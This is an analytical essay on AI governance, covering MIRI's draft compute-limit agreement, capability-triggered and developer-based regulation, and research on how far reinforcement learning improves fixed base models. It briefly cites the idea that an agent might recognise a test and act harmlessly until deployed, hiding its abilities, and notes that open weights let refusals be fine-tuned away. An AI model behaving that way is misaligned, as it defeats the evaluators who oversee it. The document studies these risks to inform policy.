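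If so, pretraining could become worthwhile again once the improvements that take little compute run out. Epoch AI expected this to happen fairly soon, because post-training could not keep growing tenfold every few months without taking up the whole budget. So in September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good text or of suitable RL tasks might prevent this. Because the prediction covers all training compute, it could also come true through a huge RL run on a modest base model, in which case a pretraining stop would still miss most of the growth.

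OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the model's scores can't settle the matter, because they don't show how the company divided its compute between the stages. The hardware for larger pretraining runs is arriving. Epoch AI estimates in its October data that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Companies may use those chips for pretraining, RL, serving customers or research. Press reports summarised by Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for inference or final training runs. A stop on large pretraining runs would still let the company continue any experiments aimed at getting more out of its existing models.

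## The case for stopping all large training, or for regulating the developer instead

A government could deal with this by limiting training at every stage. The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. It treats post-training as training and also restricts AI research, but it leaves most inference alone. Other writers would base the rules on factors such as what the model can do in tests, the company that builds it, or how people use it, rather than on the size of a training run. Most of them had reporting or testing duties in mind, so it isn't immediately clear what each proposal would halt.

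### What the MIRI agreement counts as training

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods (the small, repeated weight changes used in pretraining) or any other kind of search or learning. It names pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Distillation would count too, because it changes the student model's weights. A developer therefore can't escape the agreement by calling a run something other than pretraining. The draft counts either the operations the chips perform or the equivalent number at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to a less precise number format.

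The agreement sets three limits, at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which work together like this:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A run needs approval before it starts. The developer's government reports the run to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, provides an estimate of the compute, and gives the agency supervised access to the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. Runs of this size may use only techniques on the agency's list, so a new RL method is forbidden until the agency adds it, even if the run is well within the limits.

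The agency can ask for checkpoints during an approved run, and if they show worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it thinks the run is safe to continue. The order can cover a single run or a whole class of runs. If one company's RL run produced a model that was alarmingly good at hacking, the agency could pause similar runs at other companies too. A government that discovers a run above the limits must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval.

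The agency can also exempt work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, which may then exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. In an emergency, its head can change the limits immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change longer requires the consent of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a later document, adds that the agency may test new models in secret to decide where the limits should be.

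### The separate limit for existing models

Many existing models used more compute than the 10²⁴ limit allows. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and made them scrap dozens of large warships. Their own agreement doesn't make anyone delete a model, so it needs a rule about what people may do to the models they keep.

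Without a separate limit on post-training, anyone could use up to another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve each existing model. The RL that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that allowance but six times the post-training limit of 10²³. The extra RL behind Olmo 3.1 took at most about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the post-training limit. These are small amounts of compute for frontier companies. At MIRI's prices, 10²³ FLOP costs around $100,000.

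The draft is not entirely clear about which models the lower limit covers. Its binding text applies the limit to any post-training run, but the commentary says the limit is meant for models created before the agreement. If a developer pretrained a new model with, say, 5 × 10²³ FLOP and wanted to use as much again for RL, as some companies now reportedly do, the binding text would forbid the RL run, while the commentary suggests it would be allowed.

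A bigger gap is that the limits apply to each run, and the draft doesn't say that successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could train an existing model several times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time. Inspectors would see those runs and could refuse them, but runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total 9 × 10²³, more than the RL for R1-Zero, though they would take almost two years on the largest cluster that may stay unmonitored. The agreement restricts research into training methods designed to evade its limits, so it would probably count deliberate splitting as a violation. A clearer rule would add up all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

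### Why it restricts research too

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, any fixed compute limit gets weaker. Scher and colleagues are at least as worried about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. An invention that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could similarly weaken the agreement with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

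The agreement therefore restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The agency would classify each topic as "controlled", which researchers could continue to study under monitoring, or "banned", which governments would have to prevent them from studying. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

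Of the agreement's provisions, this ban comes closest to limiting inference. The commentary says it must cover better algorithms for pretraining, post-training and inference, although the examples listed in the article mention only training methods. Under the commentary's reading, a laboratory couldn't develop a better way for a model to search through possible answers, but it could still run a known method with a thousand times as much compute.

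A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on large runs. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them is conceivable. But it concedes that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Better scaffolding is just as hard to detect.

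The precedents for restricting knowledge are also uncomfortable. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in the private sector. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works. AI know-how is already spread across private companies and universities, so a similar rule would affect far more people.

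Critics might reasonably fear that a state could abuse the power to inspect data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that, on the current path, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave control of it to perhaps one to ten people, which would be a greater danger to freedom. That is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but it matters little to a government mainly concerned with fraud or hacking, which might prefer narrower measures.

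### What the MIRI agreement leaves alone

Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, and the draft explicitly excludes such methods from its definition of how developers create frontier models. The same logic excludes scaffolding, repeated attempts and longer reasoning. None of these methods involves a training run, so there would be nothing to approve or pause.

Chips could also keep running existing models. Inspectors would check that a data centre was doing only permitted inference, and one way to ensure this is to connect the chips with network links that are fast enough for current inference but too slow for large-scale training. The halt might increase the compute available for inference, because companies would have few other uses for their training clusters.

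Scher and colleagues left inference alone partly because inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. They also judged that, as of August 2025, existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement, and might eventually become impossible.

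They similarly warned that inference scaling could weaken the plan if governments delayed. Governments have not adopted the agreement, and MIRI's later summary keeps the same three limits. The post-training limit would still prevent another R1-Zero, but each further gain from scaffolding or inference makes the limits less effective.

As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't tell whether the chips are being used for something prohibited. Governments could extend this rule to dangerous inference, though the agency would first have to define which inference is dangerous. The plan would also lose one of its main attractions, which is that people can keep the AI services they already use.

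### A lower limit for models that reason

Ord's two-part threshold, which sets a lower limit for models prepared to use a lot of inference, was a way to decide which models to examine. A government could use the same two limits to decide which training runs to stop.

Suppose the ordinary limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and the lower one 10²⁴. DeepSeek could have pretrained V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a regulator would have had to stop the company before it began the RL for R1-Zero. The regulator would decide after pretraining, when the developer applied to teach the model to reason. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute is worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pretraining. Lowering the limit by two orders of magnitude would therefore offset 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude of extra inference, a factor of roughly 700. It would not fully offset the 10,000-fold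 increase in Ord's own example.

It is hard to decide which models belong under the lower limit. The Olmo team mixed worked reasoning into the last stages of pretraining, so even a base model may already be partly prepared for reasoning. A regulator could treat every doubtful case as a reasoning model. But most leading models now reason at length, so the lower limit would cover nearly all of them. The government would then in effect have a single limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI proposes. The two-part version would mainly help developers of models that answer quickly and cheaply.

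### Stopping when a test finds a dangerous ability

A compute limit forbids harmless models along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, if anyone could predict it. A capability trigger applies only after a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to stop training it or keep it from users.

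Several researchers have proposed ways to classify models by ability. *Beyond Training* reports that Pacchiardi and colleagues would sort general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains, and that Watson would combine compute with other sources of capability, including inference and scaffolding. A government could require training to stop when a model reaches a certain score under such a classification, but someone would still have to choose that score.

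Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-known criticism in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that researchers don't yet agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. Dangerous properties are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for one. This last problem is especially serious because the public relies heavily on developers for information about their models.

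A regulator could use outside testers and require tests for every run above a certain size, so that a developer couldn't avoid the trigger by not looking for dangerous abilities. MIRI's pause order works roughly this way. Compute determines which runs the agency can watch, and the agency can stop a run that shows signs of a dangerous ability. This suits RL better than pretraining, because the model already works when RL begins and testers can compare each checkpoint with the last.

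A rule triggered by capability tests still depends on the tests finding what the model can do. A model may do better with more inference compute or better tools than the testers gave it. Osogami (2025) adds in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that a capable agent might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until people deploy it. A stricter rule could allow for missed abilities by setting the trigger well below the level testers fear, but it wouldn't catch a model that deliberately hid what it could do.

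### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to all large AI developers, whatever kind of model each one builds. Their sample law covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest lawmakers could instead count spending on compute alone, or combine the two measures.

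One argument for regulating the developer is that AI companies resemble banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. AI products also change quickly and depend on what else the company is doing. The danger might come from a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together, each trained with too little compute to attract attention. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent and the other is weak but can give instructions for making a biological weapon.

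Regulating the developer would also avoid many arguments about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a regulator should count compute twice when a failed run restarts from a checkpoint, and how it should treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also describe a case in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train another model below the threshold. A company's spending is easier to track. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would need to update the trigger less often.

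The two authors don't propose a stop or take a position on how strict the duties should be. But a law built this way could let an agency order a covered company to suspend specified work, such as an RL run, an internal deployment or a set of scaffolding experiments. The agency could do this at any time, because its authority wouldn't depend on a particular model crossing a threshold. This would be the broadest stop considered here, and it could cover work that involves no training.

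The power to order a halt would also be the least defined. An agency could use spending to decide which companies to supervise, but not when to order a halt. For that it would need a standard, perhaps a failed safety test or poor protection of the weights, and the disagreement about which properties are dangerous would return. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law shouldn't have to settle these questions before it applies to anyone, and they want supervision to produce information that would help settle them. That is a sensible way to begin regulating, but an agency still gathering information could wait too long to order a halt.

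A billion-dollar trigger also misses small developers. Someone who repeated the RL for R1-Zero on a downloaded model would spend about $600,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample law's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately set the figure high, to spare startups and focus scarce officials on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They also mention a hybrid in which a model's properties would bring its developer under the law, and the duties would then cover all of the developer's risky activities. This could reach some smaller developers, but it would bring back the problems of counting compute or testing ability.

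American policy moved towards supervising companies in 2026. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Google proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself under government oversight. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

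These plans don't necessarily include a power to halt training. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, objecting that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. The government has intervened without such a law, but at the point of release, when the companies already had the models. ARI reports that in June federal officials in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

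### Limits on running a model

The simplest way to govern inference would be to cap the compute used for it. Osogami rejects this for four reasons. Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the model and the task. Many people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous solution. It is often unclear where one run ends, because an agent may store results that another uses later. Finally, when an agent learns as it works, inference is hard to distinguish from training.

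He would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. In the simplest version of the rule, the regulator permits sequences of T actions once experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has a very low risk, because one more action should still leave the risk low. The regulator could raise the limit again only after experience showed that sequences of T actions were also very safe. A stop would therefore interrupt the agent while it was working, and the developer could keep training new models.

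Osogami assumes that developers can identify and exclude individual actions that are harmful, which leaves long combinations as the main danger. This assumption is doubtful when one action can start a program that does thousands of things. A regulator could also count what the program does, but would then need to see inside every tool the agent uses. The rule also doesn't address a single dangerous answer to a human user. But Osogami is concerned with agents that might escape human control, and a limit on unsupervised work is more relevant to them than a count of FLOP.

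*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends more transparency and oversight at whatever new technical bottlenecks emerge as AI development changes. For inference, an obvious bottleneck is the company that runs the model for its customers. *Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in September 2026, examines twenty measures that could be used there. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven help verify the records, and seven restrict or stop the activity.

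Some of these measures are already ordinary business practice. Providers count the tokens in each request, identify their customers, limit how fast they can use a model, and suspend accounts that break the rules. Anthropic's standard limits, for example, range from 50 to 4,000 requests a minute. A regulator could order a provider to lower such a limit to slow a model's use without switching it off. Ansari's strongest measure is an off-switch that would let the provider suspend a customer, withdraw a model or, in an extreme case, close the whole service. The provider would carry out the order after the model was in use.

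Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty measures use technology that major providers already sell. This doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on them, because the rating only records that a product exists, and most ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven measures and agreed exactly on five.

The measures work best against ordinary customers. Ansari rates thirteen of them adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate, because almost all the measures depend on the provider's cooperation. Better verification could help. A chip can already run software in a sealed environment and produce cryptographic evidence of what it ran. But the main AI services don't yet offer this for inference, and Ansari rates even this measure as only partly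 effective against a state.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals. Outside controls, such as account checks, may still apply if that person uses a commercial platform, but not on a private machine. Ansari's fallback is to control the hardware. The MIRI agreement would do this for every cluster larger than 16 H100s. But 16 H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest K2-Horizon model, which takes up 758 gigabytes. The owner of a cluster that size could therefore run the model without an inspector seeing the cluster.

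## How far reinforcement learning can lift a fixed pretrained model

A halt on pretraining would leave developers with the base models they already have, so its effect depends heavily on how much RL can add to them. Most of the evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running code against tests.

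### One step of the training loop

Suppose the training software gives a model a maths problem and has it write eight solutions. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The checking program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. A common algorithm called GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each rollout:

Advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

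If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct solutions get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, usually with a cap on how much one update can change the model. The updated model attempts new problems, and the process repeats.

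A real run does this for many problems at once. The runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used batches of 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the longest lasted 7,400 steps.

The model learns only from problems on which some rollouts succeed and others fail. If every rollout fails, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the problems a model would need to learn from to go beyond what it could already do. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 rollouts have only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a success. With 1,000 rollouts the chance rises to 63 per cent, but generating them costs the developer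 about 60 times as much.

### What the RL stage costs

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is one of the few models with public figures for reinforcement learning compute, but the estimates differ. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own paper for 100,000 hours on H800 chips, which they give as 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3, R1-Zero's base model. Epoch AI puts the share at one-fifth, more than five times as high.

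The lower figure is probably more accurate. An H800 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 hours could supply at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's fraction implies about 6 × 10²³. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the rated speed, but RL rarely keeps chips close to fully busy. The lower figure, 3.75 per cent of V3's pretraining, is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the post-training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the RL cost about $200,000, a third of the $600,000 implied by Epoch AI's figure. Neither sum includes staff or earlier experiments.

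At the other extreme is Grok 4. Ord estimates that its post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 900 times the lower figure for R1-Zero and reportedly about as much as xAI used for pretraining. At MIRI's price of a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, that is around $100 million. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, according to Khatri and colleagues. The cost of an RL run can therefore range from what a small start-up could afford to what only a few companies in the world could.

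### Success in at least one of k attempts

Researchers test whether RL gives a model new abilities by comparing the trained model with its base model on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten test problems on any attempt. After RL, it has an 80 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

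| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The RL model performs almost ten times as well as the base model with one attempt, but with 64 attempts the base model solves nearly all the problems and the RL model still solves only six.

In practice, researchers generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one:

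pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78 per cent. The researchers average this over all the problems in the test.

### Whether the base model could already do it

The study that started the dispute found the same pattern as the invented example, though less extreme. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RL. It tested them on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter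 base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL version solved.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. After 450 steps, its pass@1 on new problems from the same collection had risen from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but its pass@256 had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9. After RL, the model solved some problems much more reliably but no longer solved some others within 256 attempts.

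A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and for five of six from the AIME. The base models also overtook the RL models in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to work because a solution has to pass every test. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has and does not teach it new reasoning.

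Two papers from 2026 support this for small models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL but solved after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper attributes most of the effect of short RL runs to better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

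*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before RL. It fine-tuned some models to solve a type of arithmetic problem by reasoning forwards, some by reasoning backwards, and some by either method, chosen at random. On problems longer than those in the fine-tuning data, RL raised the forward-only models to about 60 per cent accuracy and the backward-only models to about 50, where they stopped improving without learning the other method. The models that already knew both methods did better because RL taught them which one suited each problem.

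### Longer runs and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could take a model beyond what its base can do. A month later, a team at NVIDIA published the main reply. The team used a method called ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours. To keep training stable, they limited how far the model drifted from a reference version and periodically reset that reference, among other measures. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that its base did not have and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

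NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and the model stagnated or even got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, generates more rollouts for each problem. That fits the arithmetic above, because more rollouts give the model a better chance of a rare success to learn from. Yue and colleagues had seen a hint of the same effect when they raised rollouts from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end.

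The most useful recent test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found both patterns in the same two models, which had 12 billion and 14 billion parameters and were trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most of the mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base models almost never solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

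Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods that the larger model used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each version. After RL, the model used an average of 2.7 methods per question, down from 3.2. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of items in all 16 answers, while the RL model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

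This doesn't prove that RL created those methods, because a base model that uses a method 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not using it in any of 16 answers. In the theory that Cheng and colleagues propose, RL only changes how often the model picks each method it already has. The model solves more problems within 1,024 attempts if RL makes a rare but correct method more common, and fewer if RL suppresses a method that another kind of problem needs.

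Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that a model can learn new methods from a teacher. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every value of k. A little teaching can be enough. Cai and colleagues picked ten problems that a model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then ran ordinary RL. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base model's, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

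Under a halt, small developers could keep using the best existing models as teachers in this way. The company with the best model would have no stronger teacher. It could pay people to write the solutions instead, but that becomes harder as the model approaches expert level.

### Why greater reliability can be enough

A halt on pretraining would not hold capability roughly where it is, even if RL only makes existing abilities reliable. A model that finds the right answer once in 500 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, and so can a hacker who sees whether an attack worked. Someone who wants a medical diagnosis or instructions for making a pathogen usually can't, so RL can make the model useful to them by making it reliable.

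Reliability on each step also determines how long a task the model can finish. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task without an error about 8 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it succeeds about 78 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice it has gained the ability to do the whole task. Pass@k on short exam problems can't detect this improvement.

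The experiments are also far from the frontier. The largest model in the study by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model trained with as much RL as Grok 4. Evidence that small models gain few new methods from short runs is a reason for caution about RL, but a weak basis for a rule that must hold for the largest models over several years.

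### How the returns diminish

Khatri and colleagues made the most careful measurement of what further RL compute buys. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total, and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. It climbs slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share it solved before RL, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. Suppose the model starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 2, close to the value the team measured for its best recipe. At M, the model solves 40 per cent of the problems. With ten times as much compute, it solves 59.6 per cent. Another tenfold increase adds less than half a percentage point.

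The curves predicted real runs well. The team fitted one to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, extended it to 100,000, and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. This is good evidence that the gains from a given recipe on a given model eventually level off.

However, changes to the training setup can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, correcting small numerical differences between the software that generated the rollouts and the software that updated the weights raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, although the fix mattered much less in the final recipe. Letting the model reason for longer during training also raised it. Developers could keep making engineering improvements like these throughout a halt on pretraining.

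A larger model raised the ceiling too, which supports the case for stopping pretraining. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time, reached a much higher level than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. A single comparison between two models can't show how quickly the ceiling rises with pretraining.

These curves also don't show the most that RL can teach. The team measured progress on new problems from the same collection it used for training, and a score capped at 100 per cent must eventually level off. A model that has stopped improving on those problems might still learn something else from different tasks.

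Frontier companies publish much less, but there are signs that improving their models with RL takes a lot of compute. Ord suggests that RL's extreme inefficiency may explain why Grok 4 improved so little. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction for every token, while RL may give it only a single score for a rollout of 10,000 tokens.

OpenAI's charts for o1 support the same conclusion. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the model's AIME accuracy from roughly 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80. At RL's slower rate, going from 20 to 80 would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from o1 to o3. If a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is worth a thousandfold increase in inference compute,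 as some estimates suggest, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one of the earlier steps between GPT generations.

Growth on that scale was possible only because RL started from so little compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

The millionfold figure is probably too pessimistic. It combines several rough estimates, and OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of the o1 charts. The single score per rollout also does not fully explain the slow progress. If RL were always less efficient than pretraining by the same factor, it would need more compute to reach any given level, but each further tenfold increase in compute would help just as much. For the curve to be flatter, RL's efficiency relative to pretraining has to fall during training.

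One possible explanation is that rollouts get longer during training. R1-Zero's answers grew from around 500 tokens to around 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only about ten times as many steps. Developers could reduce this problem by limiting rollout length, or by using more compute on new tasks and less on repeating old ones.

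A more basic objection is that RL and inference compute aren't simply substitutes. After RL, a model can make good use of much longer reasoning, so its performance levels off later and at a higher point. People who doubt RL's future largely accept this, and add that users must then pay for the extra reasoning on every answer.

### Amplification and distillation

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how far a system can improve without human examples. It started from a network with random weights, so it had no equivalent of a pretrained base model. The network took a board position as input and produced suggested moves and an estimate of who would win.

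DeepMind first amplified the network by combining it with a search program, which ran the network thousands of times per move to look ahead. This made the player much stronger but also much slower. The amplified player played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then distilled the result by training the network to predict the moves the search chose and the outcomes of the games. The new network played better without search than the old one had, so adding search to it produced an even stronger player for the next round.

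After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best humans. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about professional level.

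A language model could go through the same cycle if its developer repeatedly trained it on its own best outputs. Each round would raise pass@1 by teaching the model to solve in one attempt some problems that had previously taken it many. It is an open question whether pass@k at large k would also rise. If it did, the next round would have new successes to train on, as in Go. Otherwise, the process would stop at roughly the limit that Yue and colleagues describe.

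Language is probably harder than Go for reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a model that strays far from what it learned in pretraining mostly produces nonsense and earns no reward. Go also has exact rules for deciding who won, and an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player. A language model's answers can be checked reliably in mathematics and programming, but not in most other work.

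The public evidence that developers do this with language models is thin. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would amount to one round. As of October 2025, he had not seen any laboratory succeed with the full cycle, and he thought this should make people more doubtful about it. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, in the August 2026 analysis of inference scaling that MIRI published, calls the evidence "circumstantial". He finds that developers train smaller models on more text than they would if they cared only about training costs. He also estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 73 a year. Both trends make it cheaper to generate the long, high-quality answers that the cycle needs. But a company that simply wanted to serve its customers cheaply would make the same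 choices, so the trends don't show that anyone is running the cycle.

### What a halt would leave possible, and how to find out

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that RL can never take a model beyond its base, there would still be a lot of room for improvement. Their 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 69 per cent of the new competition problems within 256 attempts, while the best versions after RL solved about 28 per cent in one attempt. A developer who closed that gap would more than double the model's single-attempt score without any new pretraining. Capability would therefore keep rising after a halt to pretraining, even on the view of RL most favourable to a halt.

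It is less certain whether the halt would cap capability at some higher level. The curves that Khatri and colleagues measured level off for a given model and recipe, and the larger model levelled off higher. That is the best evidence that base models impose a real limit. But the recipe and the tasks would keep changing during a halt. In the inequality g × B < D, a halt fixes B, the compute behind the largest existing base model. The RL results show that any one method raises g by a limited amount, but they don't show that g would stop rising while researchers spent the halt looking for better methods.

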